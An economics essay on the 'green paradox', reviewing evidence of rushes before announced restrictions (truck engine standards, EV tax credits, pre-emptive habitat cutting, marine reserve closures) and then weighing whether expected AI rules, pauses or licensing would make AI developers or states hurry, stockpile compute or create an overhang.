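The EU changed the rules in 2023 but kept the mechanism. The 24% rate still applies until 2030 when savings exceed 1,096 million permits, and the reserve now cancels whatever it holds above a fixed 400 million. When savings are between 833 million and 1,096 million, the reserve takes in everything above 833 million. The effect is stronger in this range than under the old rule, because each permit that companies no longer save reduces the number withheld that year by one instead of about a quarter.

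But the 2023 reform also makes the supply of new permits shrink faster, which should use up companies' savings sooner. Companies held about 1,150 million unused permits at the end of 2024. Once that number falls below 833 million, the reserve takes in no permits, and a small change in savings no longer affects the total supply of permits. If the EU stopped cancelling permits and eventually returned the whole reserve to the market, the total would be fixed again, and announced closures would affect only the timing of emissions.

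## Rushes before other announced restrictions

The green paradox is hard to test in fuel markets because nobody knows when fuel owners began to expect a policy. Many other restrictions start on a published date and apply to something that officials, companies or satellites count, such as truck sales or hours of fishing. If people rush to beat the deadline, the count should rise just before it and fall just after.

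### Measuring a rush by its peak and its dip

Economists use the term "bunching" for an unusually large number of actions just before a deadline, followed by a gap. They measure it by estimating how many actions would have occurred without the deadline and comparing that estimate with the actual number.

Suppose dealers normally sell 100 trucks a month, and a costly new engine standard is coming. In the four months before it starts, they sell 150 a month, which is 200 more than usual in total. If they then sell 50 a month for four months before sales return to 100, buyers have brought forward 200 purchases. If sales fall only to 75 a month for those four months, buyers have brought forward 100 purchases, and the other 100 are trucks that nobody would have bought without the deadline.

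The standard also makes new trucks more expensive, which can reduce sales for good. Suppose dealers sell 40 a month for four months and 90 a month from then on. They are 240 short over the four months, of which 200 are purchases that buyers brought forward and 40 are sales lost to the higher price. In general:

excess before the deadline = purchases brought forward + extra purchases

shortfall after the deadline = purchases brought forward + purchases lost to the restriction

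The peak and the dip give two equations with three unknowns, so a researcher can't work out from them alone how many purchases people simply made earlier. The researcher also needs to know the level at which sales later settle, or needs a comparison group that faced no deadline. Buying a truck early can still do harm if it is dirtier than the one the buyer would have bought later.

### Trucks bought before a stricter engine standard

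In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set stricter emission limits for new diesel truck engines, starting with the 2007 model year. The limits cut permitted soot emissions by 90% and nitrogen oxides by slightly more. The EPA expected the price of a large truck to rise by $3,230 and its lifetime running costs by $4,600. Manufacturers and analysts predicted surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000 on trucks that could cost well over $100,000. The limits applied only to new engines, so a company that bought a truck before they took effect could keep the cheaper, more familiar engine for the life of the truck.

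Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, used monthly American sales of the heaviest class of truck from 1991 to 2015. They estimated how sales vary with the economy, the oil price, the season and the year, then looked for departures from that pattern around July 2007, their date for the start of the standard. Dealers sold about 4,450 more trucks a month than expected in the seven months before and about 5,230 fewer in the seven months after. Sales averaged about 14,400 a month. The excess totals about 31,000 trucks and the shortfall about 37,000. The difference between them is not statistically significant, as one would expect if buyers had done little besides bring purchases forward.

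The match is weaker evidence than it looks. The model gives each calendar year its own average, and most of the fourteen months fall in 2007, so any decline in sales during that year would tend to appear as a peak followed by a dip of similar size. The oil price rose by 66% in 2007 and could have caused such a decline. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins acknowledge that they cannot fully separate its effect from that of the announced restriction.

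The starting date is also in doubt. FleetOwner's *To pre-buy or not* (2005), an article for truck buyers, put the changeover in January 2007. Heavy Duty Trucking's *2007 Truck Market* (2007) reported that many buyers had moved purchases from 2007 to 2006, and that dealers had stocked up on trucks with the old engines. Dealers selling that stock could explain strong sales in early 2007. But a model with a separate average for each year would miss most of a rush in 2006.

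Estimates of the total vary widely. Analysts quoted in that 2007 article put it at around 55,000 trucks, while a survey cited by NADA, the American dealers' association, put it at 104,077. ERM (2022), a consultancy, compared heavy trucks with cars and light trucks around four engine standards and found that the sales and production data generally did not support the idea of a rush. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Environmental Group Says ‘No Evidence’ of Truck Prebuys* (2022), the industry analyst Kenny Vieth called this nonsense. Dealers have a reason to make a new standard look disruptive, and groups that want stricter standards, such as the Union of Concerned Scientists, have a reason to play down the disruption. The latter's *New Analysis Shows Truck Manufacturers’ Scare Tactic* is right that earlier studies disagree about both the size and the timing.

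Still, a rush of some size seems very likely. Work Truck's *New Emissions Rules Promise Disruption in Truck Sales* (2006) reported that monthly orders had reached a record 43,100, and that buyers would normally have placed many of them a year later. It also predicted that busy factories would limit the rush. Manufacturers had far more room to expand before the previous standard, in 2002. Lam and Bausell (2007) estimated that manufacturers built 20% to 23% more trucks in the six months before it took effect. But Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found no similarly strong peak in sales in 1998, 2002 or 2010. They suggest that 2007 was different because the standard cost more and the technology was new to most trucking companies.

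Truck buyers had six years' notice of the 2007 engine standard but seem to have waited until the last year or two. The models of oil drilling and power stations show the opposite pattern, an early burst followed by a lull. The timing differs because the engine standard exempted existing equipment, while the policies in those models did not. A company therefore gained most by buying just before the standard took effect, so that it could use the exempt truck for its whole working life afterwards.

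Early buying could raise or lower pollution. A truck bought early emits more, for as long as it runs, than the cleaner one its owner would otherwise have bought later. But in Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins's model, the additional trucks also push down freight rates, which makes the oldest and dirtiest trucks unprofitable to run, so their owners scrap them sooner. The size of each effect depends on how much the early-bought trucks, the cleaner ones and the oldest ones pollute, and on how many of the oldest are scrapped.

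### Clean energy before the credits ended

When the date is known in advance, buyers have the same reason to hurry before a subsidy ends as before a tax starts. On 4 July 2025, President Trump signed a law that ended the federal tax credit of up to $7,500 for electric cars bought after 30 September. Buyers had less than three months' notice, though many had expected the change since the November 2024 election.

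By industry estimates, Americans bought a little over 300,000 electric cars in each of the first two quarters of 2025, nearly 440,000 in the third and about 235,000 in the fourth. Third-quarter sales were about 135,000 above the quarterly average for the first half of the year, and fourth-quarter sales were about 70,000 below it. Buyers brought forward some of the third-quarter purchases, but the fourth-quarter drop also includes sales lost because the cars now cost more. Separating the two effects will require sales figures from later years.

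Here buyers rushed towards the cleaner product, so the main cost was to the government. Subsidizing 135,000 additional cars at $7,500 each would cost it about $1 billion, and some of that went to people who would have bought an electric car a few months later anyway.

The same law set a deadline for wind and solar farms. Developers who began construction by 4 July 2026 could keep their tax credits, generally if they finished by the end of the fourth year after the year they started. Projects that started later had to be running by the end of 2027. For large projects, guidance from August 2025 required physical work, such as digging foundations or having a transformer made to order, and no longer counted spending 5% of the project's cost as beginning construction.

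Starting a project costs far less than building all of it, so developers can start more projects before the deadline than they could finish by then, and some of those projects may never be finished. A count of starts will therefore exaggerate how much construction the deadline has brought forward. Because a project begun in 2026 can open as late as 2030, the dip in completed capacity may come years after the deadline.

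An older deadline for wind power applied to completion instead, so turbines had to be running by the end of 2012 to earn the credit. Developers installed about 13 gigawatts that year and only about 1 gigawatt in 2013. The two-year average of 7 gigawatts is close to the 2011 figure, which suggests that developers mostly shifted the timing of projects. But Congress renewed the credit in early January 2013 and required developers only to start construction by the end of that year. This gave them less reason to finish projects in 2013 and probably deepened the dip. The renewal also meant that much of the rush in 2012 had been unnecessary.

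### Trees cut before a woodpecker could move in

The red-cockaded woodpecker lives in the old pine forests of the American South. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 bars landowners from damaging the habitat of a protected bird that lives on their land. If no woodpecker has settled in a suitable forest yet, the owner may still cut the trees to keep one from nesting there and so avoid the restriction.

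Federal guidelines from 1985 required owners to protect 60 to 300 acres per woodpecker colony, which could cost $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber. The birds usually nest in pines more than 70 years old and feed in pines as young as 30, and they can travel up to 15 miles to find a new home. An owner with maturing pines and many woodpeckers nearby therefore had good reason to worry that a colony would settle on the land.

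*Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) used government surveys of 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina from 1984 and 1990. Owners cut 385 of them between the surveys. Lueck and Michael counted the woodpecker colonies near each plot and adjusted for the age, species and value of the trees and the quality of the site. The chance that an owner would cut a 50-year-old stand during the six years was 44.1% with no colonies within 15 miles and 50.9% with 171 colonies, about the average in the area with the most woodpeckers.

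Owners in that area also cut their trees about three years younger than owners with only a few colonies nearby. Lueck and Michael think this difference more likely reflects large changes by a few owners than a small change by every owner. If one owner in ten cut at 40 years instead of 70, the average would fall by three years. The landowner Ben Cone, for example, went from cutting every 80 years to every 40 after woodpeckers settled on part of his land.

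Multiplying these differences by the area of forest gives an estimate of the habitat lost. In the Sandhills, the region with the most woodpeckers, private owners had about 63,000 acres of pine between 50 and 70 years old. A 6.8 percentage point increase in the chance of cutting means about 4,300 more acres cut. Across all ages and the whole southern coastal plain, the estimated loss is between 5,000 and 15,000 acres, enough for 25 to 76 colonies under ideal conditions. In 1990 the Sandhills had 371 active colonies, down from 590 in the early 1980s.

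Nearly all the plots with many colonies nearby were in the Sandhills, so the study largely compares one region with the rest of the coastal plain. If Sandhills owners cut earlier for another reason, such as pressure to build houses, the estimate would include those earlier cuts. The effect was also not statistically significant for colonies within 5 miles, where the threat should be greatest. Lueck and Michael suggest that some owners so close to the birds were already barred from cutting.

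Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* also found that owners close to woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut, and to clear the whole stand. Michael's *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (1998) found early cutting among forestry companies but not among other private owners. Lueck and Michael (2004) found little sign of it in the 1990s. By then the government had roughly halved the acreage it required per colony. From 1995 it also promised owners who protected their existing woodpeckers that it would not restrict them further if more arrived. The early cutting faded when the threat of restrictions did, which makes it more likely that the threat had caused it.

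In the 1980s, owners could not know when a bird would come, so the early cutting had no sharp peak, but a clear warning can produce one. Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006) describes how residents of Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, cut down mature pines after officials told them they were looking for habitat to protect. In 1999, when the state proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual annual amount within a few months, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite.

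Most of these owners would have cut their trees eventually, so the rush only brought the timber harvest forward. But the woodpecker can lose its habitat permanently, because a clear-cut stand needs about 70 years to provide good nesting trees again, and an owner who now cuts every 40 years will never have any. The owners lost little money by cutting early, since pine grown purely for timber is most profitable to cut at 30 to 35 years. They mainly lost the pleasure of an old forest and its hunting.

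### Fishing before a marine reserve closed

Landowners can choose when to cut their trees because nobody else may take them. Boats at sea often compete for the same fish, so they have a less obvious reason to hurry before a ban. If anyone may fish an area, boats should already have entered until no profit was left, and a future closure would not make another trip worthwhile.

McDermott, Meng and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The blue paradox*, using the Phoenix Islands Protected Area, a part of the central Pacific about the size of California. The island nation of Kiribati, which owns the area, closed it to all commercial fishing on 1 January 2015. The earliest online mention of a full closure that the researchers found dates from 1 September 2013, sixteen months before the closure.

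McDermott and colleagues used estimates of when individual boats were fishing, based on satellite records of their movements. They compared the future reserve with the waters around Kiribati's other two island groups, 500 to 1,000 kilometres away, where boats mostly catch the same kinds of tuna. Fishing followed almost the same trend in both areas until August 2013. It then rose in the future reserve but not in the comparison area, and fell almost to zero in the reserve when the ban began. They estimate that boats fished 130% more in the reserve than they would have without the coming closure. This extra fishing equalled what the ban prevented in its first year and a half.

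They offer three reasons why a rush could happen in shared waters, each of which would leave boats with something to gain from fish they had not yet caught. Boats may not yet have fished the area down to the point of zero profit. Kiribati sells fishing days to a limited number of vessels, which keeps some competitors out. Crews that have fished an area for years also know it better than newcomers do. Consistent with this, the fleets that already fished there most accounted for most of the increase.

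Hanich, Rotjan and colleagues (2018), in *Unraveling the blue paradox*, reject this explanation and attribute the surge to a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. They report that fishing also increased in other countries' waters and on the high seas. Tuna move east as warm water spreads. The reserve lies between one comparison area to its west and another to its east, so fish could gather in the reserve without raising the average of the two comparison areas.

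McDermott and colleagues adjusted for sea temperature, which did not change their result. The timing also supports their result to some extent, because fishing in the reserve began to exceed fishing in the comparison area in late 2013, while the El Niño became strong only in 2015, after the closure. But the Pacific had begun to warm during 2014, when much of the surge took place. Some rush seems likely, but 130% may well be too high an estimate of the announcement's effect.

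If the increase was a rush, the boats caught fish that the ban would have protected. The stock can recover in the first years of the reserve if enough fish remain to breed. Otherwise, recovery could take much longer than a year and a half. McDermott and colleagues also apply the disputed figure from this one reserve to the whole world. They calculate that if countries protected 30% of every major fishing area and each announcement had the same effect, the share of the world's fisheries under too much pressure would temporarily rise from 65% to 72%.

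### Deadlines that caused no rush

By contrast, the announcement of a smaller reserve off the coast of New England did not cause a rush. President Obama created the reserve on 15 September 2016, and most commercial fishing had to stop two months later. Lynham (2022), in *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening*, found that tuna boats appeared in the area after the announcement, although none had fished there at that time of year in 2014 or 2015. But fishing also increased just outside the boundary, because it was a good autumn for tuna.

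The boats had little to gain from rushing, because less than 1% of the fishing by the three fleets Lynham studied took place inside the reserve, and the two months did not overlap with the main squid and mackerel seasons. His result therefore cannot rule out a rush in the Phoenix Islands, where boats had more to lose and sixteen months to act.

California's farmers have had much longer notice. A 2014 law requires local agencies to stop the overuse of groundwater, and most agencies in the worst-affected areas have until 2040 to do so. Bruno and Hagerty (2025), in *Anticipatory Effects of Regulating the Commons*, compared neighbouring agencies that will have to cut pumping by different amounts. Farmers facing larger cuts might pump more while they can, or they might adapt early by planting fewer water-intensive orchards, such as almonds and walnuts, which take years to pay for themselves. According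 to a summary from UC ANR, the University of California's agriculture division, the comparison covered all 73 pairs of neighbouring groundwater areas in the Central Valley and found no detectable difference in planting or well drilling. Bruno and Hagerty also found no detectable difference in pumping.

They attribute this to farmers giving little weight to the distant future. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a loss of $1 in twenty years counts for about 15 cents today. Farmers who share an aquifer may also have had little saved water to use early, because a neighbour can pump whatever one of them leaves in the ground. However, if farmers everywhere had drilled more wells after 2014, whatever their local target, comparing neighbours would not reveal it.

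### When people hurry

| Case | Lead time | Room to act early | What people gained by acting early | Rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck engines, 2007 | Six years | Some, until factories were full | A cheaper, familiar engine for the truck's life | Probably tens of thousands of trucks |
| Electric cars, 2025 | Under three months | Cars in dealers' stock | Up to $7,500 | About 135,000 cars in one quarter |
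| Pine forests, 1980s | No fixed date | Ample | Land that a woodpecker would not use | 5,000 to 15,000 acres |
| Phoenix Islands, 2015 | Sixteen months | Boats already in the region | Fish that would soon be off limits | Up to 130% more fishing, disputed |
| New England reserve, 2016 | Two months | Little outside the season | Access to under 1% of fishing | None |
| California groundwater | Over twenty years | New wells and orchards | Gains that farmers heavily discount | None detected |

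A rush is more concentrated when the deadline is clear. Truck buyers, car buyers and wind developers all acted in the last months or years before a deadline they knew. The North Carolina landowners had no date, and they cut at a slightly higher rate over many years, a change researchers could detect only by comparing over a thousand plots. The deadline also has to be fairly near. Groundwater limits 25 years away produced no visible response, and even the truck buyers, who had six years' notice, did not react for most of that time.

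People also need spare capacity to act before the deadline. A landowner can hire a logging crew within weeks, and a tuna boat can sail to different waters, but a truck factory already running at full capacity can't fill many more orders. A rush can still happen when capacity is short if the rules only require people to start by the deadline. Wind and solar developers only had to begin construction by July 2026, so the amount they could build by then did not limit how many projects they could start.

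An announced restriction causes a rush only if acting early brings a benefit that outlasts the deadline. A truck bought before the 2007 engine standard can legally keep its old engine for as long as it runs, and a cleared field has no nesting trees for decades. If the standard had applied to every truck on the road from 2007, a company would have gained almost nothing by buying one in 2006. The lasting benefit also often makes the harm hard to reverse, because the dirty engine stays in use and the trees stay gone for as long as the owner benefits.

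Rushes are larger when those affected do not coordinate. In Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins's model, trucking companies keep buying old-style trucks until competition has removed the whole advantage of owning one. A single company that owned every truck would stop sooner, because each additional truck would lower the freight rates it earned on all the others. In the two-period example, with a stock of 80 units, an announced later tax of 20 leads competing owners to bring forward 8 units, raising the first-period total from 52 to 60. A monopolist also brings units forward, but only 4, raising the total from 42 to 46.

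## Would expected AI rules make developers hurry? The arguments on each side

Truck buyers hurried before the 2007 engine standard because a truck with an old engine stayed legal for as long as it ran. An AI developer that expects a licensing rule, a cap on training or a ban may have a similar reason to hurry. Hardly anyone has written about this, and no published work seems to apply the green paradox to AI rules by name. The closest statement is one sentence in Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on a wider subject. Barnett warns that states expecting a worldwide ban on advanced AI development might stockpile compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, which would leave them with some unmonitored capability once the ban applied. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, is not the economist who modelled a run on fossil fuel. The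 other arguments come from research on AI races, company strategy and proposals to pause AI.

### What carries over from fuel to AI

An oil owner holds oil back because a barrel sold today cannot be sold next year. AI capability is not used up in this way. Training a model ties up chips for some months, but it does not reduce the number of models that can be trained later, and what the developer learns usually makes the next one easier to train. There is no scarcity rent, so Hotelling's rule does not apply.

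In one respect, AI developers are less likely than oil owners to rush ahead of an expected rule. Oil owners who hurry sell fuel they had been keeping for later, but developers have no such reserve. Their main reason to wait is that training gets cheaper. Peter Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A company without rivals might wait a year to pay a third as much. A company with rivals usually can't wait, so there is little delay for an expected rule to shorten.

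If developers did rush, though, they could do more lasting harm than a rush to sell oil would. Burning oil early leaves less to burn later, but finishing a model six months early doesn't leave fewer models to build. It may also bring later models forward, because developers use their models to do research.

An announced restriction can leave a limited time in which an action is still legal. If a ban on large training runs starts in a year and each run takes four months, a developer can fit in three consecutive runs and can't save an unused month for later. In this respect, AI is closer to the truck and fishing cases than to oil.

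The investment effect also carries over to AI, because it does not depend on a finite stock. The distinction between a weak and a strong paradox carries over too. A weak paradox would mean that more capable models appear sooner because people expect stricter rules. A strong one would mean that total expected harm rises, even after accounting for the harm that the rules later prevent.

### Models that beat the deadline

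Grandfathering means exempting what existed before a rule took effect, or treating it more leniently. The European Union's AI Act does this for most high-risk systems already on the market when its requirements begin to apply. These systems must comply only if their design later changes significantly.

The numbers in this example are invented. A government announces that new models will need a licence from a certain date and that models already on sale are exempt. A company plans to release a model *m* months after that date. Beating the deadline is worth 90 to the company, and hurrying costs 2.5 × *m*², because each further month is harder to save than the last. Saving one month costs 2.5, three months 22.5 and six months 90, so the company hurries if *m* is 6 or less. Moving a release due in the seventh month would cost 122.5, so the company keeps its original date. If the company had planned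 one release a month, six would come out just before the deadline and none in the six months after it.

| Situation | Value of beating the deadline | Cost of saving *m* months | Releases that move |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company has room to speed up | 90 | 2.5 × *m*² | Due within 6 months |
| The same company sees a 25% chance that the rule will pass | 22.5 | 2.5 × *m*² | Due within 3 months |
| The company is already near top speed | 90 | 90 × *m*² | Due within 1 month |
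| The rule covers existing models | 0 | Either | None |

The value of 90 may be too high for AI. A truck runs for many years, but rivals can overtake a leading model within months, and an exemption is worth nothing once nobody wants the product. It is worth much more if the developer can keep updating the model and stay exempt. A loose definition of "the same model" could therefore cause more haste than the exemption itself.

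Rules that base future allowances on past use give developers another reason to hurry. Suppose a government plans to limit each company to 80% of the compute it uses for training this year. A company that would have used 100 units can use 120 instead, which raises its allowance from 80 to 96 in every later year. It might do this even if the extra 20 units were of little use now. This incentive disappears if the reference year is already over when people first hear of the rule.

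### Growing too big to ban

A company can also hope that a restriction will never apply to it. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017), the law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry study companies for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan, such as Uber and Airbnb. They describe how these companies operate in legal grey areas, try to grow "too big to ban" and mobilise their users for political support. On Oxford Law Blogs (2017), Pollman and Barry give the example of DraftKings and FanDuel, fantasy sports sites that paid millions to settle investigations and whose users helped to secure laws that let them operate.

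An AI company that expects a ban on some product, such as an AI companion for teenagers, could try the same thing. Applying the ban to existing products wouldn't remove this motive. It may even give the company more reason to win users quickly, since people who would lose a product they already use are its best hope of stopping the ban. Peter Barnett likewise expects restraint to become politically harder as the economy, the military and daily life come to depend on AI.

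However, companies want many users anyway. Uber would have tried to grow quickly even if no city had threatened to ban it. To show that an expected rule caused haste, one would have to know how much more a company spent on growth than it would have without the threat, and a study of tactics cannot show that. This kind of haste also mainly affects how quickly a product spreads, and need not lead anyone to train a more capable model.

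### States that fear being frozen in second place

A pause starting on a fixed date would leave every country with the rank it held that day. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models an agreement between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because at first 81% of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this help fades as the gap closes. A follower equally far behind but with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months.

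A follower that expects a pause therefore has a reason to buy chips beforehand, even if it can't build a better model in time. The leader also has a reason to hurry. In Gan's model, compute keeps growing during the pause, so after two years a follower that secretly broke the agreement could catch up in 5.74 months. A bigger lead at the start should give the leader more time to notice and respond. Gan studies cheating during a pause, so the incentives before it are an inference from the model. The model's numbers come from a scenario, not from measurements.

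If a pause starts at a level of capability instead of a date, the fear of being in second place should matter less, because the follower can catch up before it has to stop. Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project that Gan discusses, partly works this way. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race and would pause in 2035, when AI reached the level of top human experts. Six years would leave a lot of time to hide chips, so the plan has inspectors count them.

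Governments can also encourage haste by postponing regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises the doctrine that states should put off AI rules until they have an unassailable lead. A developer that accepts this doctrine expects rules once somebody has won, so it has a good reason to try to win. The doctrine assumes that a short period of faster development produces a lasting lead, that rules would slow developers enough to matter, and that being first adds more security than hasty deployment removes. In Gan's scenario, a rival catches up within a year if the leader halts, so the leader would have to use its lead quickly or keep racing to defend it.

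### Developers who are already racing

None of these incentives matters much if developers can't go faster than they already do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes American labs and policymakers who fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. An OpenAI researcher it quotes compares the race to the Manhattan Project. If companies already hurry because of this competition, a regulatory deadline would add little pressure.

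A second model by Gan, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), has three labs race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts half of its compute into capability research, and the transition takes 18 months. It would take 69 months under a common rule chosen in the labs' joint interest. The labs go so much faster mainly because those that arrive earlier win more of a commercial prize.

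With Gan's baseline numbers, the length of the journey in months, *T*, depends as follows on the share of compute, *x*, that a lab puts into capability research:

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5 / *x*)

At a share of 50% this gives 18 months. Raising the share to 60% saves one month. Raising it to 95% would save only 3.4 months, and would leave 5% for safety research and nothing for customers. A lab in this position could hurry a little before a deadline, but it would have to take a lot away from its other work to do so.

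The estimate depends on what the model holds fixed. Gan assumes that compute grows at a set pace and chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would pick a 50% share. Gan also holds safety work fixed, which matters more here because cutting it is the quickest way to bring a release forward. A company can decide to shorten its tests in an afternoon, while a data centre takes many months to build. Suppose the company near top speed in the illustration could drop two months of testing without losing anything. It would then bring forward releases due up to three months after the deadline, instead of up to one month. This change in timing is small but could be dangerous, since other people would bear much of the risk.

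Some expected rules give developers little reason to hurry. On 29 September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster. For the same reason, developers would have gained little by rushing to finish a model before the signing.

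Expected rules could change who develops AI even if they left the average speed unchanged. The essay *We're Not Ready* warns about regulation so full of loopholes that it relies on developers' honour. People who worry about the risks might leave AI development, while people who worry less race ahead. Work on protective measures could then fall further behind work on capabilities, even if nobody was hurrying to beat a deadline.

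### Projects that expected rules discourage

In the investment effect, an AI company that expects a cap on training in three years may build a smaller data centre today. It then has less compute for training models before the cap takes effect.

The effect is probably weaker for AI than for coal. A power station takes decades to pay for itself, whereas AI chips earn most of their money in the first few years, like Kellogg's shale wells. Chips used for training can also run existing models for customers. Companies could go on doing this under the worldwide halt that Peter Barnett describes, so a ban on training would not strand a data centre the way a ban on coal strands a coal plant. However, buildings and power connections last much longer than chips, and the loss could still be severe for a company whose business plan depends on ever larger models.

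People who oppose AI regulation often rely on this effect. The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, argues that the long-run harm of AI rules is the products and innovations that never appear. Others add that uncertainty is itself harmful. Neuillé (2025) notes in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation* that American state lawmakers introduced nearly 700 pieces of AI legislation in 2024. It is hard to plan a long project when any of these might pass, and hard to know which to hurry for. In the illustration, a 25% chance of a rule halves the number of months that a company is willing to save.

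If this argument is right, it counts against a green paradox, because developers who put off projects are not rushing to finish them. Anyone who says that expected rules will both drive investment away and make companies race needs to explain which projects companies would abandon and which they would rush. Companies might hurry to finish models that are nearly done and cancel those they have not begun, much as oil owners did in the example where they could choose their reserves.

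The evidence that legal worries stop AI projects is mixed. In *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), which shares its main title with the coal plant study described earlier, Chappidi and Singh looked at 91 abandoned AI systems from a public database of AI incidents. Legal or regulatory concerns contributed in about two-fifths of these cases. They also surveyed practitioners about 17 projects that their organisations had dropped or, in the practitioners' view, should have dropped, and legal concerns came up in only one. The database mostly covers systems that were already in use and had caused a public controversy. Many of the legal concerns involved existing data protection or discrimination law, so they tell us little about the effect of rules that people merely expect. The survey is small but more relevant, because it includes many projects that ended before release. In the survey, technical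 problems and lack of resources mattered far more than legal concerns.

Other companies prepare for expected rules. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies based on interviews, surveys and workshops with people who build AI. They report that the prospect of regulation often leads companies to write formal policies, create specialised jobs and pay for internal oversight, even before anyone can enforce a rule. Similarly, managers of American power stations used the lead time before the Acid Rain Program to try cleaner coal.

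Deng and colleagues warn that such preparation can be symbolic, with new committees that never change a product. Most of the studies also predate the spread of generative AI or leave it out, and the review calls for research inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) suggests that firms which anticipate the rules can gain a first-mover advantage. That seems plausible for a company selling software to hospitals, which have to trust it, but less obvious for a lab that mainly fears a rival will train a better model. A company could also set up a compliance department while hurrying to train its next model.

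### A jump in progress after a pause

The claim that developers would rush before a pause is different from the better-known claim that AI progress would jump after one. The potential for such a jump, which builds up during the pause, is usually called an "overhang". Developers would rush only if they expected the pause, but an overhang could build up even if nobody expected it.

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argues that a realistic pause would stop companies from training bigger models but would not stop chips from improving. If the computing power that a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.5 years, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. When the pause ended, developers could use all the added computing power at once. Belrose thinks nearly all the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from such sudden jumps, because researchers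 learn to make AI safe by working with each slightly stronger model in turn. She accepts that lifting a pause gradually would help but doubts governments would manage it.

Her argument is much weaker for short pauses. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause, and at her rate of improvement chips get only about 15% better in that time. A more basic objection to the letter, reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, is that most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. If so, the pause would not have delayed those runs and would have left no overhang.

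AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* calls the usual claim "far too strong" and asks what would have to be true for it to hold. One question is whether a lab that resumes training would catch up to where it would have been or only continue at its old rate. AI Impacts thinks the answer is somewhere in between and gives several reasons to doubt a full catch-up. A lab does a very large training run better if it has recently done a fairly large one. Better models also bring in revenue, attract researchers and speed up research, and a lab loses some of these benefits while it waits.

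A third model, from Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), illustrates partial catch-up. In it, a lab's compute doubles every six months even if the lab pauses development. After a 12-month pause the lab has four times as much compute, so it can follow its original path at the original speed with one-eighth of its compute instead of half. If it goes back to using half, it covers the 18-month path in 11.2 months, by the model's equations. It then arrives 5.2 months late, having made up nearly seven of the lost months. The model leaves out the losses that AI Impacts describes, so the real catch-up would probably be smaller.

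Most of this overhang comes from buying more chips, because the model has compute quadruple each year, while at Belrose's rate better chips add only about a third more compute per dollar. Companies would keep buying chips at the pace the model assumes only if they expected the pause to end. If they expected it to last, they would buy fewer chips, which would make the overhang smaller, but they would have more reason to finish one last model before the pause began. Developers should therefore rush more before a pause they expect to be permanent than before one they expect to be short, and the overhang should be smaller relative to the pause's length.

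An overhang also does harm only if somebody uses it all at once. AI Impacts points out that what labs could do doesn't matter if a rule stays in force and nobody can evade it. But a rule can expire, a court can strike it down, or a rival's breakthrough can frighten a government into repealing it. Gan's work on agreements suggests that a pause could also end because monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In one example, growing compute shortens the warning time until this happens after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if the cost of monitoring is halved.

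If the rule holds after the pause, the extra compute could go into safety. In Gan's scenario, a lab that first does only safety research and then retraces its path at the old speed, with all its spare compute in safety, faces an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed without a pause. The risk is 8% even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. But customers would get no service for the first two years, so it is hard to imagine a company choosing this plan.

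A comment on Belrose's post says that nobody could currently monitor an immediate temporary pause, let alone enforce it. Governments would first need time to count chips and set up inspections, and developers could hurry during that time. Sinn's worldwide cap on emissions had the same weakness.

### What the answer depends on

The size of any rush depends first on what a developer keeps after the deadline. Lawmakers largely control this for a model that runs on the company's own servers, because they can require a licence for existing models too. They have much less control once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone with enough chips can then run it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Peter Barnett notes that a cluster of only a few can run it. Nobody has found a way to verify that every copy is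 gone. Like the landowners who cut their pines before a woodpecker arrived, a developer that published its weights the day before a ban would have done something no later rule could reverse.

How much faster developers could go is harder to find out, because companies have no reason to reveal it. Judging by the arguments above, they could probably gain a few weeks or months on a nearly finished model, mostly by testing less, and very little on research that has years to run. States have more room to hurry, because a government that is behind can buy chips for years before a pause. Stockpiling by states is therefore a more serious worry than a general speed-up by companies, but only if governments expect a pause, and few seem to so far.

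Both arguments depend on whether developers believe the rule will take effect. A developer that is sure of the date might both hurry and cancel a data centre, but one that expects lawmakers to give in will do neither. Release dates could help to show whether expected rules make developers hurry. If they do, releases should cluster before deadlines that exempt existing models, but not before deadlines that cover them. If developers are already going as fast as they can, the pattern of releases should be the same before both kinds of deadline.

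## What AI firms and chip buyers did before announced restrictions

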